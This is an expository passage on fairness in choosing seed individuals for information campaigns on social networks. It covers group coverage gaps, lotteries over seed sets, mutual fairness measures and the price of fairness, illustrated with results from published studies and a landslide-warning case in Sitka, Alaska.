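In an illustration with 12 people and two seeds in each group, replacing one seed in group B closes the gap between the groups and keeps 96.91% of the total outcome. But a swap can also narrow the gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. Replacing B1 with one of its contacts does this in the example network.

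Step 3 also bounds how much better any other choice could be. The top-ranked people maximize the total minus ν times the signed gap, so the total for any other seed set with the same division and an acceptable gap can exceed theirs by at most ν times the difference between the two gaps.

### What closing the modelled gap cost

Du and colleagues compared DPA with a proportional quota filled by the people with the most contacts. In the table, the budget is 10% of the population, and the groups' shares of seeds can differ by up to 10 percentage points under DPA. For Pokec, the budget is 1% and the maximum difference is 1 point.

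| Network | Gap with proportional quotas | Gap with DPA | Total outcome kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one group with denser ties | 0.73 | 0.0003 | 85% |
| Synthetic, with hubs | 0.57 | 0.0003 | 74% |
| BlogCatalog, two communities | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 99.7% |
| Flickr, two communities | 0.64 | 0.0001 | 96% |
| Pokec, men and women | 0.10 | below 0.000001 | 99.7% |

On the Pokec network of 1,632,636 users, DPA reduced the gender gap from 0.100 to 0.00000024 and kept 99.14% of the total outcome, even with the most equal shares of seeds possible. On a Facebook network of about 2,000 people at Amherst College, it nearly closed the gender gap with equal access and kept 99.8% of the total outcome.

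Equal access reduced the total far more in the synthetic networks. In the one with hubs, closing the gap left only 66.4% of the total. In the other, no choice of seeds could close the gap, and the smallest gap averaged 0.130, still far below the limit of 0.60 for seeding that ignores the ties. The synthetic networks probably differ from Pokec because their groups were designed to have very unequal numbers of ties, while men and women on Pokec have similar numbers. A campaign can expect equal access to reduce the total only slightly when its groups are about equally well connected, but the reduction may be larger otherwise.

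The choice of seeds mattered much more than the quota. Filling the same quota at random on Pokec kept only 12% of the total outcome. Requiring exact equality would have reduced the total by at least 8.6%. With β = 1 and γ = 0.3, every group's total is a multiple of 0.1, and because the numbers of men and women have no common factor, their averages can be equal only at a multiple of 0.1. Allowing a tiny difference between the averages avoids this loss.

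DPA's tiny gaps give it only a small practical advantage over other methods. On the synthetic network with unequal density, LP-Greedy left a gap of 0.009 with a slightly higher total outcome. On Pokec, a version of LP-Greedy that respects the quota left a gap of 0.00003 and kept 99.06%. No campaign could notice such differences, especially since β and γ are assumptions. DPA's upper bounds are more useful. On Pokec, they show that no permitted seed set with a gap inside the 1-point tolerance could raise the total by even 0.2 points. DPA was also faster in that test, taking 21 seconds against 80 for ordinary LP-Greedy.

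### The separate test with cascades

Du and colleagues also ran a narrower test with the independent cascade. They always chose the people with the most contacts in each group as seeds, and varied only the division of seeds between groups to find the smallest coverage gap. They did this once with nearly equal access (a difference of at most 1 point) and once allowing a difference of up to 50 points, which is no real restriction when only 10% of people are seeds and the groups are about the same size.

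| Network | Gap with nearly equal access, p = 0.05 | Gap with the loose limit, p = 0.05 | Gap with nearly equal access, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, unequal density | 38.6 points | 23.9 points | 2.1 points |
| Synthetic, with hubs | 7.1 points | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
| BlogCatalog | 1.2 points | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Flickr | 13.8 points | 9.2 points | 2.0 points |

The access limit counted as important if the gap under nearly equal access was at least 3 points, at least one and a half times the gap under the loose limit, and larger than that gap by more than the noise. The limit met these criteria in three of the four networks at p = 0.05, all except BlogCatalog, and in none at p = 0.01. When people rarely pass the information on, coverage consists mostly of the seeds themselves, so equal access comes close to equal coverage. A programme can therefore rely on a quota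 if its seeds seldom tell others, but it has to measure coverage if it depends on word of mouth.

On two of the networks, a large gap remained at p = 0.05 even under the loose limit, so dividing the seeds differently was not enough to close it. Swaps within each group might have reduced the gap further, but the test didn't include them. The test therefore doesn't show that DPA's seeds would equalize coverage in a cascade, on Pokec or any other network. A campaign that uses DPA should simulate cascades from its seeds and, if a gap appears, try further swaps using the simulated coverage instead of the additive scores.

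## Choosing seeds by lottery, and fairness in each actual cascade

Suppose the campaign in the example network can choose only one seed. No tie connects the two groups, so one group gets no coverage whichever person the campaign chooses. All sixteen choices therefore have the same maximin score, and a quota cannot divide one seed between two groups.

A lottery can give both groups the same expected coverage. If the campaign seeds A1 with probability 0.6 and B1 with probability 0.4, expected coverage is 0.6 × 1/3 = 20% in group A and 0.4 × 1/2 = 20% in group B. No other lottery for one seed gives both groups more. The proof uses a weighted sum, 0.6 times group A's coverage plus 0.4 times group B's. This sum is at most 20% for every single seed, so its average under any lottery is also at most 20%. If a lottery gave both groups more than 20%, the sum would exceed 20%, which is impossible. The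 lottery reaches fewer people in total, 3.2 on average instead of the 4 whom A1 reaches.

Using a lottery for fairness is an old idea in economics, where the standard example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children. *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization* (Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2020) applies it to choosing seeds. Its opening example has one seed and two people, each of whom informs the other with probability 1/2. If the seed is fixed, the other person has a 50% chance of hearing the information. If a coin toss decides the seed, each person has a 75% chance.

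A lottery can help even when some fixed seed set reaches every group. With two seeds in the example network, the best fixed pair for maximin is A1 and B1, which covers 33% of group A and 50% of group B. If the campaign draws that pair with probability 7/9 and A1 and A2 with probability 2/9, expected coverage is 39% in both groups. Total spread also rises, from 6 to 6.2. The lottery does better because it can shift a little expected coverage from group B to group A, which no fixed pair can do in such small amounts. But the information reaches no one in group B when the campaign draws A1 and A2, which has a 2/9 chance of happening.

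### Drawing people or drawing sets

Becker and colleagues study two kinds of lottery. A lottery over sets gives each possible seed set a probability and draws one set. A lottery over people gives each person a probability of being a seed and draws separately for each person.

Separate draws are simpler to describe, but the number of seeds varies. If the campaign draws A1 with probability 0.6 and, independently, B1 with probability 0.4, expected coverage is still 20% in both groups. But 24% of draws select both people, which is over budget, and another 24% select nobody, so the budget k holds only on average. A lottery over sets can avoid this by including only sets of exactly k people, and the main results also hold for that version.

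Separate draws can also waste seeds. If the two people in the first example inform each other with probability 2/3, a lottery over sets gives each of them a 5/6 chance of hearing, while separate draws give at most 2/3. Becker and colleagues prove that the best separate draws always achieve at least 63% of what the best lottery over sets does. In their example the figure is 80%, and they leave open how far below that it can fall.

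### Computing a good lottery

For fixed seed sets, maximin has no useful guarantee when groups outnumber seeds, because the highest achievable minimum may be zero. A lottery always makes a positive minimum achievable, because drawing k of the n people uniformly at random gives everyone, and so every group, at least a k/n chance of receiving the information.

Finding the best lottery of either kind is still NP-hard, but Becker and colleagues give efficient algorithms that achieve, with high probability, at least

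(1 − 1/e) · OPT − ε,

where OPT is the lowest group coverage under the best lottery, averaged over draws and cascades. This holds for any number of groups, even if every person is a group of one. For lotteries over people, no efficient algorithm can improve on the factor of 1 − 1/e unless P = NP.

The error ε comes from simulation and is subtracted from the guarantee. If the best lottery gives the worst-off group 5% and ε is 5 percentage points, that group is guaranteed nothing. For 500 people, the proof needs about 800,000 live-edge graphs to achieve even that accuracy with 95% confidence.

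The algorithm for people solves a linear program. It uses T live-edge graphs, a probability xᵢ that person i is a seed, and a variable y_vt for the chance that person v hears in graph t:

maximize τ, subject to

- Σ xᵢ ≤ k,
- y_vt ≤ 1 and y_vt ≤ Σ xᵢ over everyone who can reach v in graph t,
- the average of y_vt over all graphs and all members of C is at least τ, for every group C.

The true chance that v hears in graph t is 1 − Π(1 − xᵢ), which is not linear, so the program replaces it with the sum of the probabilities xᵢ, capped at 1. If two people could inform v and each is a seed with probability 0.5, the program's figure is 100%, while the true chance is 75%. The guarantee holds because the true chance is always at least 63% of the program's figure.

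A lottery over sets would need one variable for every possible seed set, far too many to write down. Becker and colleagues avoid this with a multiplicative-weights algorithm, which finds the useful sets one at a time:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Use greedy selection to find k seeds with a high weighted sum of group coverages.
3. Reduce each group's weight in proportion to the coverage it has just received.
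4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Draw one of the resulting seed sets, with probabilities that match how often each came up.

The weighted sum in step 2 is submodular, so the greedy guarantee of 63% applies in each round and carries over to the lottery.

In the example network with one seed, B1 wins at first because it covers half of its group. Suppose each round reduces a group's weight by a tenth of its coverage, so 50% coverage reduces the weight by 5%. After eight rounds, group B's weight is below two thirds of group A's, so A1 wins the ninth. From then on A1 wins about three rounds in five, so the lottery approaches the best probabilities, 0.6 for A1 and 0.4 for B1.

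Lotteries can also relax seed quotas. Tang, Yuan and Mensah-Boateng (2023), in *Achieving Long-term Fairness in Submodular Maximization through Randomization*, require only that the expected number of seeds from each group lie within set limits. In their example, a website with room to recommend one product can't represent both male and female sellers at once, but it can alternate between them at random. One of their algorithms meets all such limits exactly, even for overlapping groups, and achieves 63% of the best value, but it relies on the ellipsoid method, which is usually slow in practice. A faster algorithm returns a single fixed set but rounds each group's minimum down, so a group with a minimum of a quarter of a seed may get none.

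### Before and after the draw in experiments

Becker and colleagues compared their lotteries with plain greedy selection, the maximin algorithm of Tsang and colleagues, and the simple rules of Fish and colleagues. They used synthetic networks of 40 to 500 people and, for the lottery over sets, seven real networks of up to several thousand people. For methods that involve a draw, including the maximin algorithm, they calculated the lowest group coverage both before the draw (as an average over all possible draws) and after drawing one seed set. Greedy selection and the simple rules each return a fixed set, so they have only one figure.

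Before the draw, the lotteries gave the worst-off group the most coverage throughout, though sometimes only by a little. This is expected, because a fixed seed set is a lottery with one possible outcome, so the best lottery must do at least as well as any fixed set. The results after the draw are better evidence for a campaign that will run once.

Those results depended on the number of groups. In the synthetic Antelope Valley networks, when the groups were men and women, the lowest coverage was almost the same after the draw as before it. When the groups combined region, gender and ethnicity, the lotteries still gave the worst-off group more coverage than the other methods did for most budgets between 5 and 50.

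In one test on two networks of physicists, the groups had about ten people each, so each network had several hundred groups for at most 100 seeds. Before the draw, the lottery over sets gave the worst-off group more than twice the coverage of a uniform lottery. After the draw, every method left at least one group with no coverage. On a YouTube network with 1,575 groups, the lottery over sets again had a large advantage before the draw, but after it the methods gave the worst-off group similar, much lower coverage.

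A lottery over seed sets can therefore be a good way to find a single seed set when there are few groups. When groups far outnumber seeds, the lottery equalizes only the groups' chances of being reached. It is uncertain how far this extends to real communities, because in most of the real networks the researchers created artificial groups, either by growing them outwards from random people or by assigning members at random.

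The individual seed sets in a lottery can also be weaker than the best fixed set. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) used lotteries over seed sets to find seeds that do well under several possible objectives at once. In a test with 100 people and two seeds, the best pair the method generated achieved, on average, 73% of what the best fixed pair could.

If a campaign draws several times and keeps the result that serves the worst-off group best, the promised chances no longer hold, because the lottery has become a search for a fixed set. In the two-seed example, redrawing until group B has a seed always ends with A1 and B1, which lowers group A's expected coverage from 39% to 33%.

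### When equal averages hide unequal outcomes

After the one-seed lottery in the example network, the information still reaches no one in one group. Someone in that group can object to the 20% figure because their group's actual coverage was zero, and everyone knew in advance that this would happen to one of the groups.

The same problem can arise without a lottery, because the cascade is random too. In *Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport*, Chowdhary, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) consider two groups in which either everybody hears the information or nobody does, each with probability 1/2. If the two groups always get the same result, every outcome treats them alike. If their results are independent, only one group hears in half of all cascades. If exactly one group hears each time, every outcome is as unequal as possible. Expected coverage is 50% for both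 groups in all three cases, so the gap in expected coverage is always zero.

They found a milder version of this in a citation network of 1,281 physics papers on two topics. With six seeds, p = 0.3 and a rule designed to equalize the groups' averages, many cascades reached almost no papers on one of the topics, although the averages were similar. The network consists of papers rather than people, and it is an extreme case because only about 6% of its ties cross between topics. But in a village of 90 people in India, grouped by mother tongue, raising p from 0 towards 0.5 also made the averages more equal and single cascades less equal.

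### Mutual fairness

Chowdhary and colleagues propose a measure that looks at both groups in the same cascade. If x₁ and x₂ are the shares of the two groups who hear in one cascade, then

mutual fairness = 1 − the average of |x₁ − x₂| over cascades.

The three cases above score 1, 0.5 and 0.

The measure comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another with as little work as possible. In a square, the horizontal position represents the coverage of one group and the vertical position the coverage of the other. Each possible outcome is a heap of sand at one point, with bigger heaps for likelier outcomes. On the diagonal, both groups have equal coverage. The task is to move all the sand to the corner where everybody hears. Moving sand parallel to the diagonal counts as no work, because it changes how many people hear but not the difference between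 the groups. The work per unit of sand is therefore its distance from the diagonal, |x₁ − x₂| / √2. Mutual fairness is 1 minus the total work, after that total is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

There is no transport problem to solve because all the sand goes to one corner, and there is only one way to move it there. Someone who has simulated 1,000 cascades can simply average the absolute difference between the two groups' coverage in each cascade. For more than two groups, Chowdhary and colleagues use the distance to the diagonal of a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

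In the one-seed lottery, the gap averages 1/3 when the cascade starts from A1 and 1/2 when it starts from B1. The overall average gap is therefore 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points, and mutual fairness is 0.6. The table compares this lottery with other choices. Its last column shows the coverage of whichever group does worse in each cascade, averaged over cascades.

| Seeds | Expected coverage, A and B | Average gap in a cascade | Mutual fairness | Average lower coverage |
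|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% and 0% | 0 points | 1.00 | 0% |
| A1 | 33% and 0% | 33 points | 0.67 | 0% |
| B1 | 0% and 50% | 50 points | 0.50 | 0% |
| Lottery: A1 (0.6) or B1 (0.4) | 20% and 20% | 40 points | 0.60 | 0% |
| A1 and A2 | 58% and 0% | 58 points | 0.42 | 0% |
| A1 and B1 | 33% and 50% | 21 points | 0.79 | 31% |
| A2 and B2 | 25% and 25% | 6 points | 0.94 | 22% |
| Lottery: A1 and B1 (7/9) or A1 and A2 (2/9) | 39% and 39% | 30 points | 0.70 | 24% |

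The one-seed lottery has equal averages for the two groups but scores lower on mutual fairness than always seeding A1, which never helps group B. Mutual fairness is an average over outcomes, so a lottery's score is the average of its seed sets' scores and can't exceed the best of them.

Mutual fairness also has a serious weakness of its own, since informing nobody gets the highest possible score. Among the pairs in the table, it favours A2 and B2, so it levels down as exact parity does. Chowdhary and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores reach, and they add a version called β-fairness:

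1 − the average of [β|x₁ − x₂| + (1 − β)(2 − x₁ − x₂)] / max{1, 2 − 2β}.

This equals mutual fairness at β = 1 and the average of the two groups' coverages at β = 0. Chowdhary and colleagues call the β = 0 case ordinary influence maximization, which is true only when the groups are the same size. In the example network, setting β = 0 leads to choosing A1 and B1, although A1 and A2 give the highest total spread.

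The choice of β matters most around one half, because informing only one group scores worse than informing nobody when β is above one half and better when it is below. At exactly one half, the formula simplifies to the coverage of the worse-off group in each cascade, shown in the last column of the table. This applies maximin to each outcome separately, and A1 and B1 score highest of any pair. When a campaign wants two groups to hear in the same cascade, one half is the most useful setting because it never rewards a loss of coverage.

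### Searching for seeds with fairer cascades

To find seeds with high β-fairness, Chowdhary and colleagues developed Stochastic Seedset Selection Descent (S3D), a random search:

1. Start with the seeds from plain greedy selection, or with the people who have the most ties.
2. Simulate cascades and draw new seeds from among the people they reach. After each draw, remove the people whom the new seed would reach within a few steps, so that the seeds don't overlap.
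3. Estimate β-fairness for the new seed set from 1,000 cascades. Move to the new set if it scores higher, and sometimes even if it scores lower, to avoid getting stuck.
4. After rejecting a set, occasionally jump to a completely random one.
5. After 500 to 1,000 rounds, return the best set found.

S3D has no guarantee. With the published settings, step 3 has about a 94% chance of accepting a set that scores 0.05 lower, so the search is almost random and depends on keeping the best set found so far. It is also slow, taking an hour and a half on small networks and about four days for only ten rounds on the two largest.

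The table compares S3D with the greedy seeds it started from. Reach is the average of the two groups' coverages.

| Network | Reach, greedy | Reach, S3D | Average gap, greedy | Average gap, S3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics papers, two topics | 32% | 25% | 10 points | 6 points |
| Antelope Valley, gender | 30% | 24% | 7 points | 5 points |
| High school, gender, p = 0.01 | 8% | 8% | 6 points | 1 point |
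| High school, gender, p = 0.5 | 89% | 87% | 6 points | 4 points |

Chowdhary and colleagues call the loss of reach minor, which is fair for the high school but not for the first two networks, where reach fell by about a fifth. Gaps tend to shrink when fewer people hear the information, so the lower reach explains some of the improvement in those two networks. It doesn't explain all of it, because the gap fell by a larger proportion than reach did. In Antelope Valley, an existing greedy rule that aims for equal averages did nearly as well, with a gap of 5 to 6 points and a reach of 26%.

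When S3D started from the people with the most ties, it sometimes improved both measures. In the high school at p = 0.5, reach rose from 83% to 88% and the gap fell from 6 points to 4. But the ordinary greedy seeds already reached 89%, so the gain in reach mostly made up for a weak starting point. Chowdhary and colleagues expect S3D to help most when between 5% and 30% of ties cross between the groups. When more ties cross, information tends to reach both groups anyway.

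### When an equal chance is enough

The case for a lottery is strongest when nothing else could serve both groups. With one seed in the example network, any choice leaves a group out, whether it is fixed or drawn by lottery. Always seeding A1 would favour the larger, better-connected group every time. If the groups have equal claims, a lottery at least gives both a real chance. The same reasoning applies when being a seed is itself the benefit, as with a single paid position. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asks when fairness requires a random choice among people who all want a scarce good, and argues that a utilitarian answer is inadequate. Adding up benefits can't explain why it is wrong to always give the position to the same person.

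A campaign still has to decide whose chances should be equal. Choosing the seed from group A with probability 0.6 and from group B with probability 0.4 equalizes the groups' expected coverage. If the probabilities matched the groups' shares of the population instead, they would be 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. With A1 and B1 as the candidates, expected coverage would then be 25% in group A and 12.5% in group B.

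Repetition makes lotteries more acceptable. In the journal version, Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues (2022) distinguish a single draw, which gives fair opportunities, from repeated draws, which also give fair results in the long run. But fair results can take many draws. If the one-seed campaign runs five times with a new draw each time, group B still has an 8% chance of never getting the seed. Seeding A1 in three of the five campaigns and B1 in the other two gives the same averages without that risk. A campaign planned to run repeatedly should therefore rotate its seeds and use chance only to decide who goes first. Philosophers disagree about how such lotteries should work over time. Gerard Vong, for example, has criticized Broome's account as unfair in these cases (Le Blevennec, 2023, *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*).

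Rotation works only if later campaigns can make up for earlier ones. News about monthly training courses probably meets this condition, but a landslide warning does not, because the next warning can't help a group with the landslide it wasn't warned about.

For a single warning with two seeds, choosing A1 and B1 is better than the lottery between pairs. The lottery raises group A's expected coverage by 6 percentage points, but in 22% of draws group B has no chance of hearing the warning. With only one seed, neither a lottery nor a fixed choice can warn both groups, so the campaign needs a second seed or another way to reach people, such as a siren.

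Du and colleagues analyse a lottery that ensures every group has a seed by fixing the number of seeds in each group and drawing only the individuals at random. They prove that, in their additive model with equally large groups, its average gap exceeds the lower limit for seeding that ignores the ties by no more than the combined effect of rounding, errors in the estimated network parameters and random variation between networks. In the example network, drawing one person from each group gives everyone in a group the same chance of being a seed. But it often picks people with few contacts, so expected coverage is 23% in group A and 41% in group B, compared with 33% and 50% for the two hubs. The lower coverage may be acceptable when being a seed is valuable in itself, but the hubs are the better choice for spreading a warning.

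## How much total spread is lost

Seeding A1 and B1 in the example network gives group B half the coverage it could have, but it informs 6 people instead of the 7 whom A1 and A2 reach. The price of fairness measures this kind of loss. Tsang and colleagues define it as a ratio:

price of fairness = highest possible total spread / total spread of the fair choice.

A price of 1 means no loss. Rahmattalabi and colleagues and Rui and colleagues use the same name for the percentage loss. The two forms convert as follows:

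loss = 1 − 1/price, and price = 1/(1 − loss).

A price of fairness of 1.05 is a 4.8% loss in total spread, close to the 5% by which the price exceeds 1. The two figures differ widely at higher prices, where a price of 2 is a 50% loss and a price of 10 is a 90% loss.

| Rule, with two seeds in the example network | Seeds | Total spread | Price | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A1 and A2 | 7 | 1 | 0% |
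| Maximin | A1 and B1 | 6 | 7/6 | 14% |
| Parity within 15 points | A1 and a contact of B1 | 5.75 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Exact parity | A2 and B2 | 4 | 7/4 | 43% |
| Exact parity on average, by lottery | A1 and B1 (7/9) or A1 and A2 (2/9) | 6.2 | 9/8 | 11% |

The price of fairness doesn't measure how much a rule improves the lowest group coverage. Exact parity with fixed seeds reduces total spread by three times as many people as maximin does, yet it gives group B half as much coverage. A rule can also have a price of 1 and still leave a group uninformed. With one seed, every choice ties under maximin, so the tie-break selects A1 and group B hears nothing. With three seeds, the price is 1 because plain greedy selection already picks A1, A2 and B1, which is also the best choice for maximin. Anyone who reports a price should therefore report the lowest group coverage with it.

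In a large network nobody knows the highest possible spread, so researchers compare the spread from fair seeds with the greedy result. Greedy selection guarantees only 63% of the highest possible spread, which could therefore in theory be almost 1.6 times the greedy result, so the measured loss may be too small. A fair seed set can also reach more people than the greedy one, which makes the measured loss negative. If the algorithm that looks for fair seeds chooses poorly, the measured loss includes the spread lost through those choices as well as the loss due to fairness.

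### Why the price has no upper limit

Tsang and colleagues prove that maximin can reduce total spread by an arbitrarily large factor. Their example is a network made up of a pair of people tied to each other and a star, which is a hub with s contacts. One member of the pair is the only person in the first group, everyone else belongs to the second, and there is one seed.

Seeding the hub informs 1 + ps people but nobody in the first group. Maximin therefore seeds the other member of the pair, who belongs to the second group and may inform the first. That informs 1 + p people, so the price is

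(1 + ps) / (1 + p).

With p = 0.1 and 1,000 contacts, total spread falls from 101 to 1.1, a factor of about 92, while the lowest coverage of any group rises from 0% to 0.1%. The worst-off group is now the large one, where one person out of 1,002 hears the information.

Small changes to the campaign remove almost all of this loss. With a second seed, maximin selects the hub and the only member of the first group, which also maximizes total spread, so the price of fairness is 1. With only one seed, the campaign can choose at random, seeding the hub with probability 0.91 and the first group's member with probability 0.09. Each group then has expected coverage of about 9%, and the price is 1.1.

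The price also can't exceed n/k for any rule that uses all k seeds, because such a rule informs at least the k seeds themselves, and no rule can inform more than n people. "No upper limit" means that the price can keep growing as the network grows.

Tsang and colleagues state that the loss of spread under diversity constraints also has no upper limit, but their example doesn't show this. In the example, all of a hub's contacts belong to a group in which the constraint requires one informed person. Seeding the hub breaks the constraint only if the hub informs fewer than one of its contacts on average, and in that case the best total spread without the constraint is less than 1.5 times the best with it.

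The claim still holds when each group's share of seeds is rounded up. Suppose there is one seed and every tie passes the information on. A hub from group X has 1,000 contacts, all from group Y. In a separate cluster, another member of X has two contacts, one from Y and the only member of group Z. Nobody has a tie within their own group, so each group is owed one informed person. Only a seed in the cluster of three meets that requirement, and it informs 3 people. Seeding the hub would inform 1,001, about 334 times as many.

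### When one person joins a second group

Tsang and colleagues warn that fairness can reduce total spread more when groups overlap, even though one seed can count for two groups.

In the example network with one seed, maximin selects A1 and the price is 1. If B2 also belonged to group A, seeding B2 would reach one of the 13 people in group A and one of the 4 in group B. No other seed would reach both groups, so maximin would select B2. Total spread would fall from 4 to 1, a price of 4, while the lowest coverage would rise from 0% to 8%. The extra membership makes it possible to reach every group, and maximin gives up any amount of total spread to do so. The price would therefore be even higher if A1 had more contacts. If A1 belonged to both groups instead of B2, the price would stay at 1.

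Under diversity constraints, adding a member to a group can raise the number of people the campaign must inform in that group. In another example from Tsang and colleagues, a hub has ten contacts who all belong to one group and have no ties to one another. With p = 0.1, the hub informs one of them on average, which meets the group's requirement. The group also includes one member of a separate pair. When the other member of the pair joins the group, the group could inform 1.1 people on average by itself, so seeding the hub no longer satisfies the constraint. The campaign has to seed the new member instead, and the price of fairness rises from 1 to 1.8. With eleven or more contacts, however, the hub meets the higher requirement too, and the price of fairness returns to 1. The example therefore does not support Tsang and colleagues' conclusion that the increase has no limit as the hub gains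 contacts.

In the networks of homeless young people, overlap between groups caused little loss of total spread. When Tsang and colleagues considered race and birth sex together, the spread without fairness constraints was 1.07 times the spread under diversity constraints and 1.13 times the spread under maximin.

### The cost of coverage parity

Requiring exact parity with fixed seeds can eliminate all spread, because informing nobody may be the only way to satisfy it. Becker and colleagues give an example with two people, each a group of their own, and at most one seed. The first person informs the second with probability 3/4, but the second can't inform the first. Only the seed is certain to hear, so the two have equal chances only if no seed is chosen.

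A lottery makes parity possible. If the campaign decides independently whether to seed each person, with probability 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second, each hears with probability 2/3. Seeding the first person for certain would reach 1.31 times as many people on average. If the lottery instead always picks exactly one of them, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, each has an 80% chance of hearing and the ratio falls to 1.09.

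Parity can still greatly reduce total spread when seeds are chosen by lottery. Becker and colleagues describe a network of n people in which half can't hear from anyone. One person in this half has ties to everyone in the other half, and those ties always pass the information on. Seeding this person informs n/2 + 1 people. If parity applies to individuals, everyone must have the same chance of hearing. The n/2 people who can't hear from others get the information only as seeds, so with one seed on average, everyone's chance is at most 2/n. Total spread is then at most 2, which means parity reduces it by a factor of at least n/4, or about 250 for 1,000 people.

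Finding fixed seeds remains hard even when some disparity is allowed. Becker and colleagues encode set cover in networks with only two groups, so that some non-empty seed set satisfies the disparity limit if and only if a cover exists. An algorithm that guarantees any positive fraction of the best spread within the limit would have to find such a seed set whenever one exists. No efficient algorithm can do that unless P = NP, whether the limit is a ratio between the groups' coverage or a difference of any size below 100 percentage points.

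For separate draws, they adapt the linear program for maximin lotteries, in which y_vt estimates the chance that person v hears in live-edge graph t. The new version maximizes the sum of all y_vt and requires every group to have the same average. Each y_vt is still at most 1, but it must now equal the sum of the seeding probabilities of everyone who can reach v in graph t. Previously, that sum was only an upper limit. The true chance of hearing is again between 63% and 100% of y_vt, so apart from sampling error, every group's coverage is at least 63% of every other group's. For example, if one group has 40% coverage, the others have at least 25%.

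Becker and colleagues also state that total spread is at least 63% of the best that separate draws can achieve under exact parity, but the program as published doesn't guarantee this. The difference is in how they treat the sum of the seeding probabilities of everyone who can reach a given person in a sampled graph. The proof counts a sum above 1 as 1, while the program forbids such a sum. If nearly everyone can reach some person in one of the sampled graphs, nearly all the probabilities can add up to only 1, so the campaign can have little more than one seed on average, whatever its budget.

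Two other methods did better in their tests. Both start from a short list of seed sets and use a linear program to find the lottery over those sets with the highest total spread, subject to a tolerance that the campaign chooses. One list contains the greedy seeds for each group and the greedy seeds for total spread at various budgets. The other combines the best set for each group with a lottery computed for maximin. Neither method guarantees a share of the best possible spread.

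On a Facebook network with two artificial groups, the first method kept 99% of the greedy method's spread and cut the gap between the groups to 23% of the greedy method's gap. Cutting the gap to 7% left only 55% of the spread. These gaps are averages over the draws, so a single draw can be much less equal.

### Measured losses

The table converts all results to percentage losses. For the two-step method of Rui and colleagues, it gives the greedy variant's range across budgets of 10, 30 and 50 seeds.

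| Network and groups | Definition | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless young people, four networks, one attribute at a time | Maximin and diversity constraints | 5–13% (price 1.05–1.15) | Tsang and colleagues |
| Homeless young people, six networks, race | Maximin | 10–17% | Rahmattalabi and colleagues |
| The same six networks | Welfare objective, a = 0.5 | 1–2% | Rahmattalabi and colleagues |
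| Antelope Valley, region | Maximin | over 28% (price over 1.4) | Tsang and colleagues |
| Antelope Valley, gender | Maximin | 2–4% | Rui and colleagues |
| Antelope Valley, gender and region | Exact parity, by lottery | 40–45% | Becker and colleagues |
| The same | Parity within 7–8 points, by lottery | 15–19% | Becker and colleagues |
| Proteins, smallest group 3% | Maximin | 15–22% | Rui and colleagues |
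| Enzymes, smallest group 2% | Maximin | 11–14% | Rui and colleagues |
| Vermont Facebook, role | Maximin | 0.3–1.9% | Rui and colleagues |
| Santa Cruz Facebook, gender | Maximin | 0.2–0.3% | Rui and colleagues |
| Gowalla, use of check-ins | Maximin | 0.8–1.2% | Rui and colleagues |
| Twitch, age | Maximin | 0.1–0.4% | Rui and colleagues |

Losses on real networks have been far smaller than in the worst cases. Becker and colleagues found at most a small loss of total spread when they tested lotteries for maximin. On Pokec, the method in *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* nearly equalised the modelled outcomes of men and women while keeping most of the total outcome. But the losses in the table for the same synthetic towns range from 2% to 45%, depending on the groups and the definition of fairness, so a small loss when groups are defined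 by gender is little evidence that the loss will be small when they are defined by region.

The loss also depends on the algorithm. On the protein network with ten seeds, greedy selection on the lowest coverage lost 35% of the spread, LP-Greedy 26% and the greedy variant 22%. All three had the same maximin objective, so at least 13 of the 35 percentage points came from a poor choice of seeds. A campaign that finds a large loss should try a second algorithm before attributing the loss to the fairness definition.

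Once most of the gap has gone, small further improvements in fairness can greatly reduce total spread. In the six networks of homeless young people, with 20 seeds, plain greedy selection left an average gap of 17.2 points. The welfare objective with a = −5 cut this to 3.6 points and lost 4.6% of the spread. Maximin cut it to 2.3 points and lost 10.5%. Reducing the gap by the final 1.3 points therefore lost more spread than reducing it by the first 13.6. Part of the difference may again come from the algorithms, since Rahmattalabi and colleagues used the method of Tsang and colleagues for maximin, which has no useful guarantee at such small budgets.

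### Landslide warnings in Sitka

Sitka, Alaska, has more than 8,000 people and frequent landslides. Training everyone to prepare for a landslide isn't feasible, so Rahmattalabi and colleagues studied how to choose residents who would pass the advice on. They identified 5,940 people and divided them into 16 groups by age, political views and how long they had been in the town. The groups ranged from 112 settled Democrats aged 65 or over to 693 Republicans aged 30 to 65 in the transient fishing community.

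The researchers had no map of who knew whom, so they interviewed 14 residents between 2018 and 2020 about the town's groups, cliques and isolated people. Based on the answers, they assumed a probability of a tie, between 0% and 10%, for two people in the same group and for two people from each pair of groups. They checked these figures with several of the interviewees and used them to generate random networks. They then chose seeds for budgets of 2% to 10% of the population, with p = 0.25, and averaged the results over 20 networks.

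Varying the exponent a produced a trade-off curve for each budget. The table shows the ends of the reported range, with maximin for comparison.

| Choice | Coverage gap | Loss of total spread | People informed for every 1,000 under plain greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare objective, weak aversion to inequality | 26 points | 5% | 950 |
| Welfare objective, strong aversion to inequality | 4 points | 36% | 640 |
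| Maximin | about as low as with strong aversion | over 40% at worst | under 600 at worst |

Moving from one end of the range to the other narrows the gap by 22 points but leaves 310 fewer people informed for every 1,000. That is a heavy loss for a safety warning, and much larger than we would expect from the networks of homeless young people. Even so, the town shouldn't necessarily stay at the end that informs the most people, where one group's coverage is 26 points below another's. The choice depends on how badly the least-informed group would fare in a landslide, which the curve doesn't show.

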